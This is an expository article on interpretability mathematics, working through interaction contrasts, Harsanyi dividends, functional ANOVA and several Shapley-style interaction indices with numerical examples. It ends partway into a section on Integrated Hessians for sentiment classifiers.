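# Measuring interaction effects in neural network behavior with Shapley interaction indices and functional decomposition

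## What an interaction is and how it is computed from a network's outputs

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the codes for the words of a sentence, and returns numbers, such as a score for how favourable a film review is. To explain a score, researchers often divide it among the parts of the input, which they call features. The division is easy to interpret when each feature adds its own amount regardless of the rest of the input. Often, however, a feature's effect depends on other features. The word "not", for example, may change the score little by itself but a great deal next to "good". Features interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features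 on an outcome, and its examples include "not, good" and "not, bad" in film reviews.

Most of the tools for measuring interactions are older than the networks they are applied to. Functional ANOVA, which splits a function into separate and joint effects, comes from statistics and goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, and several later indices for pairs of players come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to share a payoff among players who earn it together. Integrated Hessians was made for neural networks and uses the network's second derivatives. All of these methods build on a comparison of four outputs.

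### Two cues and four outputs

For example, a network might score film reviews, giving positive scores for praise and negative scores for complaints. Its input is a sentence about a film with two cues, the words "never" and "boring", each of which can be switched off by replacing it with a neutral filler. The invented scores below are for two such networks, which score only one of the four versions of the sentence differently.

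| Cues present | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "never" only | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| "boring" only | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| both | −2.3 | 1.2 |

In either network, "never" alone moves the score by −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, and "boring" alone moves it by −1.8 − 0.2 = −2.0. If the effects add, the two words together should move it by −2.5, from 0.2 to −2.3. That is the output of network A. The output of network B is 1.2, a move of +1.0 in the opposite direction. The interaction contrast puts a number on the gap:

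interaction contrast = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For network A it is −2.3 + 0.3 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 0. For network B it is 1.2 + 0.3 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 3.5.

The interaction is also the difference between one word's effect when the other word is present and its effect when the other is absent. In network B, adding "boring" lowers the score by 2.0 without "never" and raises it by 1.5 with "never", a difference of 3.5. Adding "never" lowers the score by 0.5 without "boring" and raises it by 3.0 with "boring", which is also a difference of 3.5. Because the calculation is symmetric, it does not identify "never" as the word that flips the effect of "boring", although that is a natural way to describe negation.

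Epidemiologists use the same expression for disease risk. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, apply it to lung cancer, where the risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.0095 for those who only smoked, 0.0067 for those exposed only to asbestos and 0.0450 for those with both exposures. The contrast is 0.0299, or about three more cases per hundred people than the sum of the two separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol call a positive contrast super-additive and a negative one sub-additive.

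The contrast depends on which of the network's outputs is used to compute it. A classifier typically computes a logit, a score z that can be any number, and then converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the logits for neither cue, the first only, the second only and both are −4, −2, −2 and 0. Each cue adds 2, with or without the other, so the contrast is exactly zero. The matching probabilities are about .02, .12, .12 and .50, and their contrast is about +.28. Both results are correct for the same network and sentences, so the claim that two cues interact is incomplete unless the output is specified. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit as the output for classifiers with several classes.

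### Many features

A real sentence has more than two words, and a contrast between two of them depends on what the rest of the sentence is doing. To handle this, researchers borrow the value function from game theory. It assigns a number v(S) to every set S of features, which Sarpong and Commey describe as "the prediction when only features in S are observed". A network cannot run on part of an input, though, so something has to stand in for the features outside S. Write x for the input under study, R for the features outside S, and X for an input drawn at random from the data. The three usual choices are:

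- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where the absent features take fixed reference values b.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], an average over the absent features that ignores the values of those present.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], an average over the absent features given the values of those present.

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are statistically independent. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that the baseline version also agrees with them if, in addition, the network's function is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed and b is the mean input. In other cases the choice matters, because a different baseline can change an interaction and correlated features can make an additive function appear to have one. The baseline version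 takes one run of the network for each set S, while the marginal and conditional versions are averages that have to be estimated from many runs.

Once v is fixed, the contrast of features i and j can be taken against any background T, meaning any set of other features that are present at the time:

Δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The two-cue example had an empty background. Adding a third cue, the word "supposedly", to network B's input makes eight versions of the sentence. The right-hand column of the table lists the Harsanyi dividends, which are computed from the same eight outputs.

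| Cues present (S) | Output v(S) | Dividend m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| never | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| boring | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| supposedly | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| never, boring | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| never, supposedly | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| boring, supposedly | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| never, boring, supposedly | −1.4 | −3.0 |

With "supposedly" in the background, the contrast of "never" and "boring" is −1.4 + 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.0 = 0.5, compared with 3.5 without it. To get a single number for the pair, we must either pick one background or average over backgrounds. Several pairwise indices take this average, but with different weights.

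The Harsanyi dividend, also called the Möbius transform, avoids averaging. It is the part of the output that appears only when every member of a set is present, after all smaller sets have had their share:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ m(T), summed over all sets T strictly inside S

Unrolling the recursion gives an alternating sum of outputs, m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), taken over all subsets T of S. For a pair, this is the interaction contrast at the empty background. For all three cues, it is −3.0, because adding "supposedly" lowers the contrast of the other two words from 3.5 to 0.5. The output for any set is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, so the eight numbers in the right-hand column sum to −1.4, the output with all three cues present. A pair's contrast at background T is the sum of the dividends of every set that contains the pair and otherwise only members of T. With "supposedly"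 as the background, this is 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5.

Three features are manageable. With d features there are 2^d dividends, and nobody can read a million of them. The Shapley value condenses them into one number per feature, the feature's effect on the output averaged over all orders in which the features could be added:

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], summed over all T without i

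For "never" there are four effects to average. The word moves the output by −0.5 when added first, by 3.0 after "boring", by −0.4 after "supposedly" and by 0.1 after both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the result is 0.3. A shorter route runs through the dividends, because the Shapley value splits each one equally among the members of its set:

φ(i) = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all S that contain i

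For "never" this is −0.5 + 3.5/2 + 0.1/2 − 3.0/3, which is 0.3 again. "Boring" gets −1.0 and "supposedly" gets −0.9. The three values sum to −1.6, the full change from 0.2 to −1.4. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula and showed that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) lists this summing property as one of those conditions.

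Equal splitting loses information, however. In the two-cue version of network B, "never" has a Shapley value of −0.5 + 3.5/2 = 1.25 and "boring" has −2.0 + 3.5/2 = −0.25. A purely additive network in which the words contribute 1.25 and −0.25 has the same Shapley values, so the two networks cannot be distinguished by these values alone. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, by the developers of shapiq, a software package for these calculations, gives a more realistic example. For one expensive house near San Francisco, latitude and longitude both had positive Shapley values in a model of Californian house prices. After the developers separated out pairwise interactions, latitude had little effect of its own, and its contribution came from its interaction with longitude.

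Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The model scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.54 for the baseline. Added alone, the word "but" lowered the score, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". The example illustrates the method, but one sentence and one model can't establish how such models treat "but" in general.

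Computing a contrast at one background takes four values of v. Computing exact Shapley values, or exact dividends for every set, takes all 2^d values, which is more than a million for 20 features. Herren and Hahn point out that this is an old problem in the design of experiments. Evaluating every set amounts to a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the manipulated factors. When a full design is impractical, experimenters run a chosen fraction of the combinations and give up information about some of the higher-order interactions. With networks, each run usually takes little compute, and the difficulty is the number of runs.

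### Functional ANOVA and its link to the dividend

Dividends and Shapley values describe one input at a time. Functional ANOVA splits the whole function, relative to a distribution of inputs, into a constant, one-variable effects and interaction terms. For independent inputs the terms are

f_∅ = E[f(X)]

f_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − Σ f_T(x), summed over all sets T strictly inside S

and f(x) is the sum of all of them. Written out for features 1 and 2 of three, as Herren and Hahn do, the pair term is

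f₁₂(x) = E[f(x₁, x₂, X₃)] − E[f(x₁, X₂, X₃)] − E[f(X₁, x₂, X₃)] + E[f(X₁, X₂, X₃)]

This has the signs of the interaction contrast, with averages where the contrast has single outputs.

Independence gives the terms two useful properties. Every term except the constant averages to zero over the data, and no two terms are correlated. The variance of the output therefore splits without remainder:

Var f(X) = Σ Var f_S(X), summed over all non-empty S

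An analyst can then say what share of the network's variation across the data comes from a given pair.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the Harsanyi dividend m(S) at an input x equals the ANOVA effect f_S(x) when both are computed from the same value function. The proof is by induction on the size of S. For the empty set, both quantities are v(∅). For any larger set, each quantity is v(S) minus the corresponding terms for all proper subsets of S, so if those terms match, m(S) and f_S(x) match too. The proof doesn't use independence, so the result holds for all three value functions. It follows that the Shapley value divides each ANOVA effect equally among the features in it. With three features, φ(1) = f₁ + (f₁₂ + f₁₃)/2 + f₁₂₃/3.

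Does the pair's ANOVA term then equal the plain interaction contrast? Usually not, because "absent" now means "averaged over the data" and no longer "switched off". Two binary cues show by how much. Let the first be present with probability p and the second with probability q, independently, and write C for the interaction contrast. At the input where both are present, the pair term is

f(1,1) − E[f(1, X₂)] − E[f(X₁, 1)] + E[f(X₁, X₂)]

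The first two pieces come to (1−q) [f(1,1) − f(1,0)], because with probability q the average contains f(1,1) itself, which cancels. The other two pieces do the same thing averaged over the first cue, so together they subtract

(1−q) { p [f(1,1) − f(1,0)] + (1−p) [f(0,1) − f(0,0)] }

Collecting terms leaves

(1−q)(1−p) { [f(1,1) − f(1,0)] − [f(0,1) − f(0,0)] } = (1−p)(1−q) C

The factor is small when nearly every sentence in the data contains both cues, because the average output then already includes most of their joint effect and little is left to credit to them at this input. When p = q = 0, the factor is 1 and the term equals C, as in the baseline version with both cues off.

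Coding conventions can introduce a similar factor. Some statisticians record a cue as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022), a paper on models of binary data, notes that this choice affects the meaning of interaction terms. For the same function of two cues, the coefficient on the product is C under 0/1 coding and C/4 under −1/+1 coding.

For network B, where C is 3.5, the formula gives the following.

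| p ("never") | q ("boring") | Pair term when both are present | Pair's share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.43 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.52 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 65% |

The pair term is a local score that describes one input, and the variance share is a global score that describes a population of inputs. Here they move in opposite directions, although the network is the same in all three rows. When both words are rare, a sentence that contains them has a pair term close to the full contrast, but such sentences are so few that the interaction accounts for little of the variance. When each word appears in half the sentences, the pair term for a sentence with both is only a quarter of the contrast, but the interaction accounts for most of the variance. The variance share also has no sign, whereas the pair term in network B is positive when both cues are present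 or both are absent, and negative when only one is present.

Fumagalli and colleagues computed global scores for a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Median income explained almost none of the variance by itself, but a good deal once they counted its interactions, particularly those with latitude and longitude. An attribution based only on separate effects would have given median income almost no importance.

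### Interaction in the function and mechanism in the network

All of these quantities depend only on inputs and outputs, so two networks with the same input-output function have the same contrasts, dividends and ANOVA terms, even if they are built differently. A large contrast therefore does not by itself show that some component inside the network combines the two features. VanderWeele and Knol make a similar distinction in medicine between statistical interaction and the claim that some people would fall ill only if both causes were present.

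There is direct evidence that the step fails for neural networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logical functions, including XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is a pure case of interaction. Each input alone raises the output by 1, but the two together leave it at 0, so the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. When both inputs are 1, their Shapley values are both zero. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and outputting 1 if either holds.

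The XOR network in their main illustration had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They enumerated its sub-networks and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Within a single sub-network, they found several ways of assigning logic gates to the neurons that fitted the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could be implementing the intermediate steps. They tested these matches causally by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the neurons, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, each at more than one location.

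Researchers who could examine every neuron in these tiny networks still could not settle on one mechanism by the criteria of one research programme, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that networks implement. A contrast of −2 is computed from four outputs, without examining any neurons, so it is even less able to distinguish the candidate mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is needed, since one that predicts the network's behaviour, or allows someone to change it, may be good enough. An interaction contrast can meet the first standard for the inputs it covers, because it predicts the output when the two cues are switched on together, whichever algorithm the network uses.

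## Three-feature functions on which the indices disagree

In network B, the interaction contrast of "never" and "boring" was 3.5 when "supposedly" was absent and 0.5 when it was present. The Shapley interaction index averages these two contrasts to 2.0. The Shapley-Taylor index weights the first more heavily and gives 2.5, and the Harsanyi dividend uses only the first and gives 3.5.

The indices can disagree only when there are at least three features. If an experimenter switches only "never" and "boring" on and off, the only background is the empty one. The Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give it a weight of 1, so all four equal the interaction contrast. An experimenter who manipulates two cues and holds everything else fixed therefore doesn't need to choose among them.

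### How each index weights the backgrounds

For features i and j out of d, each index averages the contrast over all sets T of other features:

score(i, j) = Σ w(T) Δij(T)

The weights sum to 1 and depend only on t, the number of features in T. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also depend on an order, the size of the largest set that gets a score. The table uses order 2, so only single features and pairs get scores.

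| Index | Weight w(T) | With d = 3: third feature absent | With d = 3: third feature present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | t! (d − t − 2)! / (d − 1)! | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1 / 2^(d − 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 · t! (d − t − 1)! / d! | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 · (t + 1)! (d − t − 1)! / (d + 1)! | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 if T is empty, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

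The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of the four averages. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Owen defined the index for pairs, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, mistakenly believed that nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before.

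Two of the formulas average the pair's contrast over random orderings. The Shapley interaction index treats the two features as one block, shuffles the block with the other features, and takes the contrast against whatever comes before the block. With three features, the third comes before the block half of the time. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, shuffle all the features separately and take the contrast against those that come before both members of the pair. The third feature then comes first a third of the time, so the contrast gets weight 2/3 without it and 1/3 with it. The Banzhaf index uses no ordering and weights every background equally, which is equivalent to including each other feature with probability 1/2.

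Why do three rows of the table agree when d is 3? Suppose each of the other features is present with probability p, independently, and average the contrast. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that integrating this average over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. The Banzhaf index fixes p at 1/2. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap integrate over p as well, but with the densities 2(1 − p) and 6p(1 − p). With only one other feature, k, the average contrast is

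(1 − p) Δij(∅) + p Δij({k})

The average is linear in p, so only the mean of p affects the result. The mean is 1/2 for the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap, and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. With four features, the average also contains a p² term, and all four indices can differ.

### Why four axioms do not settle the weights

Shapley's conditions for single features have natural counterparts for interactions:

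- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: features that the value function treats alike get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output has no interaction with any other.
- Efficiency: all scores up to the chosen order sum to the change in output from no features to all of them.

Grabisch and Roubens showed what the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms imply for a pair's score. By linearity, the score must be a weighted sum of the outputs v(S). If i is a dummy, that sum must be zero, so the weight on any set containing i must be the negative of the weight on the same set without i. The same argument applies to j. The score is therefore a weighted sum of interaction contrasts, each combining four outputs. Symmetry makes the weight on each contrast depend only on the size of its background, but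 the three axioms do not determine the weight for each size.

With efficiency, the scores are unique when only single features are scored, but not when pairs are scored too. Take a function that outputs c when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. If only single features get scores, symmetry and efficiency force each score to be c/3. If pairs also get scores, each feature receives some amount a and each pair some amount b, and the only requirement is that 3a + 3b = c. Giving every feature its Shapley value and every pair zero would satisfy all four axioms, even though those scores measure no interaction.

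Each index therefore needs a further principle. The Shapley interaction index uses the recursive axiom, which requires the score of i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. This extends the idea that an interaction is a change in one feature's effect to functions of many features. If single features get Banzhaf values instead, which average a feature's effect equally over all sets of other features, the same axiom gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Neither index satisfies efficiency. With the Shapley interaction index, the single-feature scores already sum to the whole change in output, and the pair scores are added to that sum.

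Fujimoto and colleagues found the recursive axiom technical and "tailor-made", and derived both indices without it. They replaced it with an axiom about partnerships, which are groups whose members have no effect until all of them are present. Because a partnership acts like a single player, the axiom requires its score to be consistent with the score it would get if merged into one player. This gives the index a better foundation, but the scores still don't sum to the output.

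Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and add the interaction distribution axiom. Under the new axiom, if a function is a pure interaction among the members of a set, smaller sets receive a score of zero unless they are of the highest order allowed. In the example above, a must therefore be 0 and b must be c/3. Their Shapley-Taylor index is named after the Taylor series. Below the top order, each score is an interaction measured at the empty background, like a derivative at the starting point, and the top-order scores include the remainder.

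Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, consider both extra axioms less natural than Shapley's own. They start from another known property of Shapley values, which is that they are the coefficients of the best additive approximation to v under a particular weighting of the errors. Faith-Shap adds pair terms to the approximation. Let g(S) be the sum of the scores of every single feature and pair inside S, plus the output with no features. The scores minimise

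Σ μ(S) [v(S) − g(S)]²

where μ(S) is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)] for a set of s features, and C(d, s) is the number of such sets. The fit must be exact when no features or all features are present. Among indices defined by a best fit of this kind, Tsai and colleagues prove that only this one satisfies all four axioms. The fit is exact everywhere if the function has no interactions above the chosen order, a property that *TT-FSI* (2026) also gives as a reason for using the index.

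Like Faith-Shap, the Shapley interaction index has a least-squares justification. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) obtains the index by solving a weighted least-squares problem for each order in turn. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues point out in their software paper, *shapiq* (2024), that the two approaches use only slightly different weights for pairs.

### Three features that add up and also multiply

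Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the indices on a function of three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃

Without the third feature, the contrast of the first two is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With it, the contrast is (3 + c) − 2 − 2 + 1 = c. The weights from the table give the pair a score of c/2 under the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap, and c/3 under Shapley-Taylor. The pair's dividend is 0 because c is the triple's dividend.

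The first of these results also follows from the recursive axiom. If feature 2 is always present, the game on features 1 and 3 is x₁ + x₃ + c · x₁x₃, apart from a constant, and the Shapley value of feature 1 is 1 + c/2. If feature 2 is always absent, the product is never active and the Shapley value of feature 1 is 1, so the difference is c/2.

For Shapley-Taylor, the interaction distribution axiom keeps the product out of the single-feature scores, so each of those scores is 1. The three pairs must share c equally, so each gets c/3.

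Faith-Shap requires a small minimisation. By symmetry every single feature gets the same score a and every pair the same score b. The exact fit with all three features present requires 3a + 3b = 3 + c, so b = 1 + c/3 − a. With three features, μ(S) is the same for all sets of size one or two. The true outputs are 1 for one feature and 2 for two, while the approximation gives a and 2a + b. After substituting for b, the quantity to minimise is

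(a − 1)² + (a − 1 + c/3)²

The minimum is at a = 1 − c/6, where b = c/2. The approximation is c/6 too low for each single feature and c/6 too high for each pair, so the squared errors over these six sets sum to c²/6. Shapley-Taylor fits single features exactly but is c/3 too high for each pair, so its squared errors sum to c²/3, twice as much.

Faith-Shap fits the function better overall, but its single-feature scores don't match the features' individual effects. Each feature raises the output by 1 when added alone, but its score is 1 − c/6 because the single-feature scores offset the large pair scores in the fit.

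### A majority of three

The second function outputs 1 if at least two of the three features are present and 0 otherwise. When the third feature is absent, the output is 1 only if the first two are both present, so their contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. When the third is present, either one of them is enough, so the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The pair's contrast is +1 without the third feature and −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap weight these two values equally, so each gives the pair a score of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor weights them 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The pair's dividend is 1, and the triple's is −2, the change in the pair's contrast when the third feature is added.

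| Index | Product: each feature | Product: each pair | Majority: each feature | Majority: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 + c/3 | c/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1 + c/4 | c/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | c/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the majority function, every pair of features interacts strongly but has a Shapley interaction index of 0, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the features act independently. The two features are complements when the third is absent and substitutes when it is present, and the index averages these opposite effects to 0. The recursive axiom gives the same result, because feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2 whether feature 2 is always present or always absent, though for opposite reasons.

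The additive function (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 has the same single and pair scores as the majority function under both the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, but it outputs 1/3 with one feature and 2/3 with two, where the majority function outputs 0 and 1. The scores therefore cannot distinguish them. Listing the contrast at each background does, and with three features this requires only the eight outputs already needed for the average.

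The same cancellation occurs with more than three features. Suppose a function of d features outputs 1 once at least k are present, with k between 2 and d − 1. A pair's contrast is +1 when k − 2 other features are present, −1 when k − 1 others are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each background size the same total weight, 1/(d − 1), so the +1 and −1 contrasts cancel and every pair scores 0.

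Dhamdhere and colleagues take this as evidence against the index, since a majority vote is "all about interaction". Shapley-Taylor fits that description better because it gives every pair a positive score and single features zero. However, the sign of the pair score depends on whether features are added to an empty input or removed from a full one. Starting with all three features and removing them one by one swaps the small and large backgrounds. The two contrasts are still +1 and −1, but the Shapley-Taylor score changes from 1/3 to −1/3, while the indices with equal weights stay at 0. The positive score therefore reflects the greater weight on nearly empty inputs as much as it reflects the majority rule.

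### Inflated pairs and an overloaded top order

The charge by Dhamdhere and colleagues against the Shapley interaction index is that it inflates interactions. In the product example, the three pair scores sum to 3c/2, although the product contributes only c to the output. The excess grows with the number of features. For a pure product of n features, the pair scores sum to n/2, while the output changes by 1. The other indices behave differently, as their weights show:

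| Features in the product | Shapley interaction index | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.18 | 1 | 2.45 |

With three features, the index treats each pair as a single player that splits c equally with the remaining feature, so each of the three overlapping pairs receives c/2. The scores therefore sum to 3c/2, which is a problem for a user who wants to divide up a prediction and reads them as shares of the output. Each score is still a correct average, and a user who wants to know how strongly two features interact across typical backgrounds has no reason to add them.

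The same paper also considers a natural correction, which subtracts half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two members. In the product example this leaves each feature with

1 + c/3 − ½(c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6

Dhamdhere and colleagues report a score of 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, because a feature that can only raise the output gets a negative main effect above that threshold. It applies equally to Faith-Shap, which gives the same single-feature and pair scores for this function.

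Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor pushes everything into the top order. At order 2, single features get only the effect they have when added to an empty input, and the pairs have to absorb all the rest. To show the consequences, they describe a task for up to eleven people. Each person adds one unit of payoff and each pair of people costs p units through poor cooperation, but the payoff is zero unless at least two people take part. Tsai and colleagues expect scores of about 1 per person and −p per pair. For p = 0.1 they report the following:

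| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.113 |

The results differ because the indices weight the backgrounds differently. A pair has 512 possible backgrounds among the other nine people, and its contrast is −0.1 in 502 of them. The contrast is 1.9 in the empty background, where two people make the task possible, and −1.1 in the nine backgrounds with one other person. Shapley-Taylor gives the empty background 2/11 of the weight, which is enough to make the pair's score positive, while Faith-Shap gives it only 1/22.

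With p = 0.2, the payoff for all eleven people together is zero, so every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, even though groups of two to ten people earn a positive payoff. This is a serious defect if the scores are meant to describe the function across groups of all sizes. It matters less if the analyst wants to know what one person would achieve alone, since 0 is then the correct answer. The example also favours an index fitted to many backgrounds, because the intended answer of 1 per person and −p per pair describes all groups except those of size one.

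### n-Shapley values restore the sum

The correction that Dhamdhere and colleagues considered for pairs extends to every order. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, which include scores for sets of up to n features. The sets of size n get their Shapley interaction index, and each increase in n adjusts the scores of the smaller sets so that the total still equals the output. The adjustment is

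new score of S = old score of S + B(n − |S|) × Σ Shapley interaction index of every set of size n that contains S

where the B terms are Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6. *shapiq* refers to these scores as k-SII.

In the product example, each feature starts with a Shapley value of 1 + c/3. At n = 2, each pair gets c/2, and each feature loses half the sum of its two pair scores, leaving 1 − c/6. The total is 3(1 − c/6) + 3c/2 = 3 + c, as efficiency requires. At n = 3, the triple gets c, each pair becomes c/2 − c/2 = 0, and each feature becomes 1 − c/6 + c/6 = 1. These effects match the terms of the original function, with 1 for each feature and c for the triple.

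For the majority function, the scores at n = 2 are 1/3 for each feature and 0 for each pair. At n = 3, the triple scores −2, each pair changes to 0 + 1 = 1, and each feature changes to 1/3 − 2/6 = 0. The correction at n = 2 therefore makes the scores add up to the correct total, but the interactions appear only at n = 3.

With three features, n-Shapley values at order 2 are always identical to Faith-Shap, but the two can differ with four. For a pure product of four features, n-Shapley values give 1/3 to each pair and −1/4 to each single feature, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5. Both sets of scores sum to 1.

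When the order equals the number of features, n-Shapley values are the Harsanyi dividends for any function. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree at order n if the function has no interactions among more than n features and absent features are averaged out with the marginal value function. With the conditional value function, the features must also be independent. If two of these indices disagree at order 2, that suggests interactions among three or more features, as long as the indices use the same value function and sampling error is small.

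Such interactions were common in the standard classifiers that Bordt and von Luxburg examined in 2022. They computed the average number of features in an interaction, weighted by the size of its effect, for four types of model on four small tabular datasets. The additive models had no interactions by design and were fairly accurate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate and had very high degrees of interaction. For models like these, the choice of pair index can change the explanation of the same predictions.

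Researchers have not settled on one index. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, compute the Shapley interaction index for models that take graphs such as molecules as input, and mention that k-SII follows directly from it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) covers n-Shapley values and the index they are based on, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives formulas for Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor. Two papers can therefore report different "Shapley interactions" for the same pair of features in the same network and both be correct.

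## "This movie was not bad": Integrated Hessians on sentiment classifiers

The Shapley-based indices compare a network's outputs with features switched on and off, and the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) uses derivatives instead. Its method, Integrated Hessians, moves all the features gradually from baseline to input and measures how the effect of one feature changes with another along the way. The paper's main examples come from classifiers that label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

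### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Hessians builds on Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring single features that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. It follows a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, averages the derivative of the output with respect to feature i along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travels:

φi(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + s(x − b)) ds

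The scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness, which corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values.

Since φi(x) is itself a differentiable function of x, Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time. The result, Γij(x), is the part of feature i's score that depends on feature j. Differentiating φi with respect to x_j brings out a factor s, because f receives x_j only as b_j + s(x_j − b_j). The second integration, over a variable t, shortens the distance x_i − b_i to t(x_i − b_i). For two distinct features this gives

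Γij(x) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + st(x − b)) ds dt

When i and j are the same feature, the factor x_i − b_i in front of the first integral also changes with x_i, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γii(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + st(x − b)) ds dt + (x_i − b_i)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂x_i² (b + st(x − b)) ds dt

Completeness now holds at two levels, since the terms Γij for a fixed i sum to φi(x) and all the terms together sum to f(x) − f(b). Janizek and colleagues interpret Γii as the main effect of feature i, which is what remains of φi(x) after subtracting the feature's interactions. Because Γij and Γji are equal, a pair's share of the output is 2Γij.

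For a function of two features, the interaction contrast is also an integral of the mixed second derivative, but over the whole rectangle between baseline and input. Integrated Hessians evaluates that derivative only along the rectangle's diagonal from baseline to input. Substituting u = st reduces its double integral to a single one, which gives the point a fraction u of the way along the diagonal a weight of −u ln u. These weights integrate to 1/4, so if the mixed derivative is constant, Γ12 and Γ21 add up to only half the contrast.

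### Half of a product becomes main effects

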